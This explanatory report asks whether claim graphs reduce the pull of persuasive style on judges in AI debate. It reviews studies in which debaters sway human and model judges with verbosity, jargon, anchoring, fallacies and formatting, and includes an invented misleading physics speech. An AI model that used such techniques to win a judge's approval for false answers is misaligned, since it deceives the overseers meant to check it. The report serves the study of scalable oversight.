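# Do claim graphs reduce the pull of persuasive style in AI debate?

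## AI debate, its judges and claim graphs

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person or a language model and usually knows less than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to check unaided. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. RLHF works only to the extent that the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In a debate, the judge also hears from a second expert system that has a reason to point out errors in the first system's answer.

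In AI research, "debate" can also mean several models discussing a problem and taking a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this practice from debate before a judge, which is the subject here.

### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate in Irving and colleagues' paper, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps on the instruction that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater gains whatever the other loses), so each learns to maximize its own chance of winning. After training, the user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

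Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out nearly everything else about the two places, but Irving and colleagues think that is fine as long as the debaters are strong. A debater with a better line of argument would have used it, so the line the judge sees is evidence about all the others. They compare this to Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a master's move but can count the score once two masters have finished the game.

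The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory. Replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Alone, *H* can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater supplies evidence for *H* to check, the pair can settle problems in NP. With two debaters alternating, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, Alice has a further statement, and so on, until *H* accepts:

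∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Debate with optimal play and polynomially many turns settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. But the theorem assumes that the judge, *H*, is limited in speed and never makes a mistake, so it doesn't cover a judge who finds confident speakers more believable.

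For human judges, Irving and colleagues rest their hopes on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw in it. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Theorists have since studied one way it can fail, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument so large that the opponent is sure it contains an error but cannot find the error efficiently. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol that avoids this problem for questions whose answers are sufficiently stable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) considers the judge's own weaknesses and suggests that debate amplifies the way judges already respond to their biases. A judge willing to correct a bias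 once someone points it out may end up less biased, while one who enjoys having it confirmed may end up more biased.

### A judge who knows less

Debate is intended for AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors, and it would have no purpose if the judge could answer the question alone. To test debate today, researchers need a question whose answer they know but that the judge cannot answer. Irving and colleagues did this by giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that the debaters have an advantage in knowledge rather than in reasoning.

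Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned this into the setup that many later experiments copied. They used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters, who in most sessions were humans standing in for future AI systems, could read the story, but the judge could not. General knowledge is almost no help because the stories are fiction. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software verified as verbatim. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so a single round could reveal at most 1.8 percent of one. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small score penalty for every extra round because an endless debate would eventually disclose the whole story.

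In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden story and used language models as debaters. They also capped each transcript at 900 words, partly to keep length from influencing the model judges.

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to create a gap in knowledge, but it may exaggerate the benefit of debate. A judge who cannot see the text benefits whenever a debater quotes the right sentence, even if the surrounding argument adds nothing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* raises the concern that some of the benefit comes from retrieving evidence and not from better checking. Other studies use a gap in ability instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) pairs weaker judge models with stronger debaters on tasks that include mathematics and coding, and *Humans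 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses human judges who lack expertise in the subject. The kind of gap matters for persuasive style, because a judge who can check a claim has less need to rely on how it sounds.

To find out what the opponent contributes to debate, Michael and colleagues compared it with a procedure they called consultancy. A single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. The consultant is randomly assigned the right or wrong answer, so a judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time. The consultant gets twice a debater's character limit, so that each round contains as much text as a round of debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single model tries to please a rater who can't verify what it writes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as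 Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

Consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant must defend a randomly assigned answer. Real assistants do not decide at random whether to argue for a falsehood, and another procedure can look good merely because this one is so bad. Some studies therefore let the consultant choose which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses this version, known as open consultancy.

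### What the reward pays for

A debater's reward depends on the judge's approval, so truth matters only through its effect on that approval. Khan and colleagues accordingly define persuasiveness as how often a judge picks a debater's answer. They have each pair of debaters swap sides, then average the results, so that neither gains an advantage from being assigned the easier answer. They call a debater more persuasive than its opponent if its average win rate exceeds one half. One can compute this rate without knowing the correct answer, which makes it both attractive and dangerous as a training signal.

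Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. In their formal model, two debaters who know the state of the world choose answers and then argue. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome, and the debate error is the distance between that outcome and the true answer. A design promotes truth if the error is zero whenever both debaters play optimally. This standard is demanding because a design must meet it even after training has found the best ways to win, including ways the designer never thought of.

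One special case in their paper shows where style does its damage. Suppose that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another and that the judge weighs each correctly. The judge's belief in Alice's answer, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against), is then a plain sum: the starting belief plus the strength of each piece of evidence, which counts as negative if it favors Bob. Kovařík and Carey's judge reacts to nothing else. For a judge who also reacts to presentation, the sum needs one more term:

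belief = starting belief + evidence + (Alice's style − Bob's style)

Under this formula, Alice can gain as much from a more impressive delivery as from a new fact of equal weight, and training will favor whichever is easier to produce. Debate's main defense is that if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and equally good at sounding impressive, their style terms cancel, leaving only the evidence. A consultant has no opponent, so its style term remains. Even in a debate, the terms don't fully cancel when a cue suits one answer better than the other, for instance when the false answer makes the more vivid story. Real judges also may not simply add style and evidence together, as the formula assumes.

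Irving and colleagues admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous," and found that the obvious fixes made the problem worse. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest, for example, requires a definition of honesty that nobody has and gives the debaters a reason to collude. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the usual answer, which is to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation and to have judges credit only arguments made in good faith. Both remedies require the judge to recognize manipulation once it is pointed out.

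Even a debate format that removed all influence of style could let a false answer win. Kovařík and Carey study feature debate, a simplified game in which a debater's only move is to reveal the true value of one feature of the world, so debaters cannot lie or use persuasive style. If each debater has *N* turns and the answer depends on at most *N* features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. For example, to show that every condition on a long list holds, the honest debater must demonstrate each one before the turns run out, while the opponent can spend every turn on something irrelevant.

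### From speeches to claims

In Kovařík and Carey's framework, the language in which debaters communicate is one of the things a designer may choose. Most experiments use a free-text transcript, ordinary prose speeches read in order, although researchers experimented early with more structured formats. A claim graph is one such alternative. It is a set of short statements, called nodes, joined by links, called edges, that show which statement supports or attacks which. The vacation debate yields a small one:

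| Node | Statement | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You should go to Bali. | none |
| 2 | Bali is warmer than Alaska. | supports 1 |
| 3 | Your passport will not arrive in time. | attacks 1 |

Bob's reply about the expedited service would become a fourth node, attacking node 3. Logicians call this structure a bipolar argumentation framework, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines in the standard way as a set of arguments, a set of attacks and a set of supports. Without Bob's reply, the attacks are {(3, 1)} and the supports are {(2, 1)}. Some versions also allow an attack on a link. For example, a traveler who doesn't care about the weather can accept node 2 but deny that it supports node 1. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) represents such an objection by adding an empty node in the middle of the link for the objection to attack. A claim graph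 drawn as a diagram for human readers is called an argument map.

The debaters may write the graph's nodes themselves, or a person or a model may extract them from finished speeches. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) instead converts graphs into a dialogue. It keeps the text and order of the arguments but removes the links, so a model judge has to work out which arguments attack which.

Claim graphs appeal to people worried about persuasive style because a claim can be recorded the same way however it is worded. If Alice had told the judge that "the issuance timeline for your travel document is incompatible with your departure window," a good extractor would still have written node 3. *GRASP* (2026) introduces a dataset of machine-generated debates for a similar reason, to isolate attack and defense from "rhetorical and stylistic variation." Kovařík and Carey set aside the older literature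 on argumentation frameworks, partly because it takes the arguments and their structure as given, while they wanted to know how arguments relate to the world. Their reservation applies to claim graphs too. The graph above records that node 3 attacks node 1, but it doesn't show when the passport will arrive.

### Where style ends

Style here means features of presentation that can change while the claims and evidence stay the same, such as length, tone, order and layout. Content means the claims, the evidence cited for them and the relations asserted between them. A debater's choice of which true facts to mention, even a cunning one, is therefore content and carries over unchanged into a claim graph.

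Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built a similar distinction into an experiment. They gave their model debaters a content plan, which fixed what to argue and which evidence to use, and a style plan, which governed the wording. The plans did not fully separate content from style. The researchers changed the content plan both to make a speech more verbose, by adding a supporting reason, and to create an anchoring effect, in which early information influences later judgment, by changing where in the argument earlier information reappeared.

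Hedges cause the same trouble. Adding "probably" to "your passport will not arrive in time" changes the tone, which a judge may hear as modesty or as weakness. It also changes the claim, because a passport that arrives in time refutes the original sentence but is only evidence against the hedged one. If an extractor deletes "probably" as a matter of style, it attributes to Alice a stronger claim than she made, which is easier for Bob to attack. If it keeps the word, the node still contains a cue about confidence. For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent may attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. A number such as 80 percent would at least make the commitment explicit, though a debater can exaggerate a number just as easily.

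Whether claim graphs are worth adopting therefore depends on three questions. Does presentation influence judges when the content stays the same? Does a graph remove that influence, or does some of it remain in the wording of the nodes and in new cues, such as how many nodes each side has? And does removing it make verdicts more accurate? Removing it could make them less accurate if honest debaters tend to explain themselves more clearly, because judges would lose a useful clue to who is right. Some experiments have found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

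## How presentation sways human and machine judges

The most direct evidence on human judges comes from the detective-story experiment that Liu and colleagues ran at Brown University and released in October 2026. They used four short mysteries with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had blamed most, so the false answer was always plausible. Both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts, while the judges read only the debate.

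Each debate has six speeches. Both sides lay out the facts without accusing anyone, then both make their arguments, then both give rebuttals. Liu and colleagues generated a plain version of every debate, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four interventions, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. In the anchoring versions, the speaker picks one early fact and measures everything else against it. In the fallacy versions, the speaker relies on one of seven faulty kinds of reasoning, such as a false dilemma. The jargon versions describe ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms, and the verbosity versions are longer because they give an additional reason. Each story has one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones (four interventions, on either side, in two versions), which makes 68 debates in all.

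The researchers recruited 400 people online. Each read one debate and chose the side that seemed to accuse the real culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. The researchers excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369 judges.

### Separating influence from correctness

Judges found the real culprit about 51 percent of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates. The manipulation could still have swayed them, because Liu and colleagues applied it to the true side in half of the manipulated debates and to the false side in the other half. A push toward the manipulated side would raise accuracy in one half and lower it in the other, which could leave overall accuracy unchanged.

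To measure the push itself, they ignored which suspect was guilty. They called the first speaker side A and the second speaker side B, and gave each debate a value *X*: +1 if side A was the manipulated one, −1 if side B was, and 0 if neither was. They then fitted this model to the judges' choices:

log-odds of choosing side A = α + β*X*

Here α is the judges' general leaning toward side A, and β is how far a manipulation moves them. In the sum that represents a judge's belief, β does the work of the style term. Its estimated value was 0.37, which means that manipulating a side's speeches multiplied the odds of choosing that side by about 1.44. The raw choices show where the estimate comes from:

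| Manipulated side | Judges | Share choosing side A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| B | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A's share was 17.2 percentage points higher when A was the manipulated side than when B was. The average shift toward the manipulated side is half of that difference, or 8.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The middle row of the table doesn't fit this account well. Side A did slightly better in the plain debates than when its own speeches were manipulated, so in the raw numbers the whole effect comes from manipulating side B. This may be chance, since only 72 judges read a plain debate, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The fitted model puts side A's share in the plain debates at 61 percent. The comparison between the top and bottom rows doesn't depend on the plain debates.

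The 8.6 points also depend on how strong the evidence was. Judges as a group were close to evenly split in these debates, which is when a given shift in log-odds changes the most verdicts. If the evidence alone would have led 90 percent of judges to one side, and style simply added to its effect on the log-odds, the same β would shift the result by only about 3 points. Presentation should therefore matter most when a debate gives the judge little basis for a decision.

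### How far the result reaches

Liu and colleagues could not establish an effect for any single intervention. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but only 72 to 76 judges saw each intervention, and every interval includes zero. The study also found no evidence that the four differ in strength, though it was so small that it could only have detected a large difference.

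Some of the four interventions change content as well as style. The verbosity speeches add an extra reason, and a fallacy changes how the evidence is said to support the conclusion. Jargon tests style most directly, because the facts and the plan of the argument stayed the same, but its interval runs from −3.9 to 17.8 points, which includes zero. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that a debater can gain from this mixture of techniques even when its position is false, but weaker evidence that it can gain from wording alone.

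The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. Before recruiting anyone, they showed each manipulated debate to six language models and compared the verdicts with those on the plain version. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already swayed at least one model, not the effect of a typical wordy or technical speech. This selection is not unrealistic, because a debater in training would get similar feedback from its judge. But Liu and colleagues told the models which techniques to use, so they did not test whether training produces such speeches.

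A larger limitation is that Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's as they were in the plain debate. The opponent was answering a fixed summary of the other side's claims, so it could respond to the accusation but could not object to the jargon or point out the fallacy. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when the opposing side has a chance to respond, but they did not test the value of objections to the presentation itself, which advocates of debate count on.

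Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed in difficulty. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 72 percent on the easiest story to 29 percent on the hardest. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of speaking order from that of difficulty.

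### Few judges could name the manipulated side

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about biased arguing, defined in the questionnaire as presentation or reasoning that might sway a judge. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55 percent said they had noticed some, but so did 49 percent of those who had read a plain debate, which suggests that many were guessing. Only 30 percent correctly named the manipulated side, and 11 percent identified the technique, with verbosity the easiest to recognize.

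The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. This may be because people discount a manipulation once they notice it. But the judges voted before identifying a side as manipulated, and someone who has just voted against a side may be readier to call it biased. Even if the first explanation is right, noticing the manipulation did not make judges more accurate. Those who noticed it were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the rest. That is what one would expect when the manipulated side is telling the truth half the time, since distrusting a speaker for using jargon doesn't help a judge work out who committed the crime.

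Judges who said they knew the technique in question were swayed by it as often as those who didn't. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

The evidence judges focused on may have mattered more. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. Most of this difference comes from one story about a stolen necklace. In that story, 85 percent of the judges who cited physical evidence, such as heel marks in a carpet, identified the thief, compared with 25 percent of those who cited something else, often that a colonel could have hidden the necklace in his large pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Across all the manipulated debates, judges who cited physical evidence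 still sided with the manipulated speaker 69 percent of the time.

### Formatting, length and tone with model judges

Researchers can test model judges far more cheaply than human ones, and can show them the same content in two forms. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with five models. For each of 50 questions, every model compared an answer in markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold type) with the same answer in plain prose. The models saw each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first answer would cancel out. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown. A judge unaffected by formatting would score 0, and one that always chose markdown would score 1.

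Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. The preference was strongest on factual and technical questions and weakest on creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 showed none. Headings and lists may well make a technical answer easier to use, so some of the preference could reflect a real advantage.

Length had a less uniform effect. Soumik paired short answers with expanded versions that were nearly three times as long but added no facts. Llama 3.3-70B and the two Gemini models preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. All five judges favored the longer answer when the extra length added substance. When Soumik cut a good answer to about 40 percent of its length, each judge chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time.

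| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for padded answer | Preference for padded answer, judging step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

A preference between two equally good answers does little harm by itself. The greater worry is that a cue will make a judge choose the worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure this. They started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For the stylistic cues, a model then rewrote each pair so that the worse answer had the cue and the better one lacked it, and a second model threw out pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was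 better. The benchmark reports the percentage of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong:

| Judge | Greater length | Citations | Attractive formatting | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 35.3 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 5.9 |

These percentages overstate the damage to the stronger judges, because they count only the verdicts that changed for the worse. Some verdicts change whenever a judge sees reworded answers. Across all 12 cues in the benchmark, some of them unrelated to style, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by about 22 points.

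Stronger models thus do better overall, but accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how well a model resists the cues. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models (models that score answers during training), each right on about 83 percent of the original pairs. One lost 11 percent of its correct verdicts when the cues were added, and the other lost 23 percent. Accuracy alone would therefore give a lab no reason to choose one over the other as a debate judge.

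Adding meaningless text to an argument can also make it more persuasive. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and another then argued for a wrong option. The first model switched to the wrong option 46 percent of the time, and 66 percent of the time when the message also included the persuader's step-by-step reasoning. When meaningless filler of the same length replaced that reasoning, the rate was still 62 percent, so most of the increase had little to do with the quality of the reasoning. The models did not ignore content completely, because inserting a different model's reasoning about the same question cut the rate to 32 percent. The persuader had no opponent, so the setup is closer to consultancy than to debate.

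In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects when judges scored one answer at a time. Seven models rated answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without surface cues such as extra transitional phrases, citations or a note about what other reviewers had thought. Most of the favorable cues barely raised scores. The five that tended to raise them did so by an average of 0.02 to 0.24 points, depending on the judge. Unfavorable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered its score.

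The difference between scoring and choosing probably explains much of the conflict with Soumik's results. When two answers are equally good, a slight preference can decide which one a judge picks, but it may be too small to change a whole-number score. Debate requires a choice, so the comparisons are the better guide to it. But the asymmetry that Xu and colleagues found matters in debate too, since a debater whose speech carries an off-putting cue gives its opponent an advantage.

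All of these model judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models. The judges also differed widely from one another, which is a reason to test any model judge before relying on it.

### People and models on the same items

Few researchers have shown people and models the same material. Soumik and one other person judged 30 of the markdown pairs and chose markdown 57 percent of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 83 percent, Llama 73 percent and GPT-4o 53 percent. The models could also declare a tie, so Llama was more one-sided than it appears from its 73 percent alone. It picked plain prose only 3 percent of the time.

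The two people agreed with each other on 53 percent of the pairs, barely more than chance, so they seem to have had no shared view for the models to match. Two people are a tiny sample, but the margin of error on their combined rate is about 13 points, and four of the models fall outside it. Formatting therefore appears to sway some model judges much more than it sways people.

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judges on the same spoken conversations. The models mostly agreed with people when one answer was clearly better or the criteria were explicit, but they showed biases toward length and position.

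Six models and 369 people judged the same 68 transcripts of the detective debates. The models' verdicts shifted by about 25 points, compared with 8.6 for people on the same measure, but this isn't a fair third comparison because the researchers had discarded every debate that failed to move the models in the intended direction. The individual verdicts are more informative, and they show that a debate that reliably moves one judge may not move another. For two of the stories, including the quarterback one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the same suspect in all 17 versions, while some of the other models changed sides repeatedly.

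### What the cheaper remedies leave behind

Replacing speeches with a claim graph is a large change, and simpler measures might be enough. The easiest is to ask a model judge to reason step by step before it decides. In Soumik's tests, this reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, which left 70 to 80 percent of the original bias. As the last column of Soumik's results above shows, it made no judge less inclined toward the longer, padded answer, and GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly preferring that answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt made models only slightly harder to persuade.

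Soumik also tried a stronger procedure, in which the judge scored each answer on five criteria, reasoned step by step, and repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary chatbot answers, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58 to 69.5 percent, the largest improvement for any judge on that benchmark. Yet the model's preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can therefore improve overall while remaining just as sensitive to style, and a test that measures only overall agreement would miss that sensitivity.

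Telling the judge to ignore formatting takes even less effort. Soumik recommends it but did not test it. Related instructions have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues told models to check a message's logic and evidence and look for merely rhetorical claims. This reduced persuasion more consistently than step-by-step prompting, but they warn that it can also stop a model from changing its position when it should. Xu and colleagues told their judges to be strict. The average score fell from about 8.5 to about 5.5, but the judges still penalized unfavorable cues far more than they rewarded favorable ones.

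Zhou and colleagues also retrained the judge on examples in which the worse answer carried a misleading cue. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced the share of correct verdicts lost to the cues from 26.9 to 10.8 percent, while the same training without those examples reduced it only to 20.7 percent. But the retrained judge was right more often when the worse answer had the cue (77 percent of pairs) than on ordinary pairs (72 percent). A misleading cue should not make the task easier, so the judge had probably learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer, which it always was in the training examples. If so, the judge would penalize an honest debater for writing well.

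It may also be possible to reduce the bias by changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. In three open models, Xu and colleagues found directions in these activations that correspond to particular cues. When they pushed the activations for an answer without the cue along the matching direction, the model gave it the biased score. Pushing the opposite way on an answer with the cue brought its score back close to normal. A push of the same size in a random direction had less than a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence about the cause of the bias, not as a finished remedy. The method requires access to the model's internals and doesn't help human judges.

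In 2024, Dubois and colleagues proposed length-controlled win rates, which correct statistically for the effect of length. The calculation uses many comparisons to estimate how the chance of winning rises with the difference in length, then works out what the win rate would have been had the answers been equally long. Soumik mentions this correction but did not test it or measure the bias it leaves. The method has two drawbacks for debate. It corrects a win rate over many contests, but a judge has to decide a single debate. It also doesn't separate padding from substance. In the verbosity versions of the detective debates, the extra words contained an extra reason, and a correction for length would have removed the credit for both.

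Debate researchers have usually kept length from swaying judges by limiting how much each side may write, as Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues did. If both debaters use their full allowance, neither can win by writing more, but they can still compete over how many claims they fit into the space.

Uniform formatting works in the same way. If the judge sees every speech as plain prose, or every speech as markdown, it has no difference in markup to reward. Soumik recommends this too, again without testing it. Using markdown for both sides would keep whatever help headings and lists provide on technical questions. But software that strips out bold type and bullet points doesn't change the sentences, so the jargon, citations and assertive tone remain.

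## What turning a speech into a claim graph removes

Turning a speech into a claim graph changes it more than a length limit or a ban on bold type does, because the sentences have to be rewritten. Someone has to split the speech into claims, rewrite each claim to make sense alone, merge repeated claims, label which claims support or attack others, attach the evidence and show the result to the judge. Each step can remove some of the speaker's style, and most can also damage the content.

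### A speech for the wrong answer

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates OpenAI ran in 2019 about short, tricky physics problems. In one debate, the debaters disagree about how the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

In fact the level does not change. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice exactly fills the space that the ice and the bubble took up below the surface. The following speech, invented for illustration, argues that the level goes down:

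> The water level falls. Any competent physicist will confirm it. Picture the bubble, a fat silver pearl trapped in the ice, shoving the water aside. Most of that air probably sits below the waterline, where the submerged gaseous phase contributes to volumetric displacement. When the ice melts, the pearl bursts and the air escapes into the room. The consequence is inescapable: the air was taking up space underwater, the air has gone, and so the level drops. There is no way around this. Take away the bubble, and the water it was pushing up must sink back. The level goes down.

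The speaker sounds certain, states the conclusion four times, puts a simple point in technical language, compares the bubble to a pearl, and hedges once, with "probably."

### From speech to graph

Most software for splitting text into claims comes from fact-checking, which checks each claim separately. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents an extractor called Claimify, which uses a language model to find anything verifiable in each sentence and delete the rest. A good extractor takes the number of stars and the number of stripes from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and drops "iconic." The same rule removes the silver pearl and "There is no way around this." The line about competent physicists is mostly a boast, but it also makes a checkable claim about what physicists think, so an extractor might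 keep it.

Rules made for fact-checking only partly suit debate. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI agents, excludes predictions, opinions and recommendations from its claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, filters out rhetorical questions and speculative statements. But an extractor for debate has to keep predictions such as "the water level will fall" and recommendations such as "you should go to Bali", which makes it harder to exclude mere rhetoric.

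Splitting a sentence into claims also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson cite a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York, which yields one claim for each state but could also yield "California exists." The number of nodes therefore depends partly on how finely the extractor splits sentences.

Next, each claim has to make sense on its own, so "that air" becomes "the air in the bubble." If the extractor adds too little context, the claim's meaning can change. Suppose John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" could be false if he opposes them in health care. When Metropolitansky and Larson checked claims against web searches, restoring the missing context changed the verdict on about 12 percent of Claimify's claims. If Claimify can't determine which of two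 meanings the author intended, it discards the whole sentence, even the clear parts, so one vague word in a debate could remove a speaker's sound argument.

*CREDENCE* (2026), a method for breaking sentences into claims, requires that no two claims be near-paraphrases of each other, so the four statements of the conclusion become one node. Merging is harder when the statements differ in confidence. The speaker first says that most of the air is "probably" below the waterline, and later says without a hedge that it "was taking up space underwater." A single node must be either hedged or unhedged, so merging these statements stops the speaker from sounding careful in one sentence and certain in another.

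Repetition is worth keeping when it comes from independent studies, because two with the same result are better evidence than one. A speaker who repeats a claim adds no evidence. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system that builds argument graphs from collections of documents and keeps claims that report the same finding as separate nodes, linked as replications.

Language models have difficulty labeling the links. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 models whether one statement in a student essay supported another, attacked it or did neither. Their best method had an F1 score of 0.63 on support and 0.43 on attack. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The attack score is rough because only 42 of the 2,407 pairs were attacks, and newer models may do better, but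 attacks are the links that matter most in a debate.

A second model can check the finished graph, but it also makes mistakes. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026), by the same researchers, tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on 112 graphs that human annotators had drawn correctly. The model objected to 11 of them, in some cases because it mistook a statement that blocks an argument for one that supports it. It did catch at least 96 percent of each kind of structural error that the researchers had planted, such as a circular chain of support.

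The evidence comes next. *AgenticFinBench* links each claim to the shortest passage that states it, and *GroundWork* records where each node came from. In a debate about a hidden story, the evidence would be a verified quotation. The ice speech cites nothing at all, which the finished graph makes plain:

| Node | Statement | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The water level falls when the ice melts. | none | none |
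| 2 | Air below the waterline pushes water aside. | supports 1 | none |
| 3 | Most of the air in the bubble is probably below the waterline. | supports 1 | none |
| 4 | The air in the bubble escapes when the ice melts. | supports 1 | none |

The four statements total 37 words, compared with 101 for the speech. The opponent's reply, that the melted ice exactly fills the space below the surface, would be a fifth node, which would attack node 1.

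The judge may see the graph as a table, a list or a diagram. Someone still has to choose the order and layout, which are matters of style. The links can also mislead. A bipolar argumentation framework records support between pairs of nodes, so nodes 2, 3 and 4 look like three separate reasons for the answer, although the argument needs all three together.

### What remains of the speech

| Feature | In the speech | Outcome | Reason |
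|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | "There is no way around this" | Removed | It asserts nothing about ice, air or water |
| Repetition | The conclusion, four times | Removed | One node holds all four |
| Vivid detail | "a fat silver pearl" | Removed | The comparison is not evidence |
| Jargon | "submerged gaseous phase" | Altered | Node 2 makes the same point in plain words |
| Order | The conclusion comes first and last | Altered | Links replace the sequence, but the layout creates a new one |
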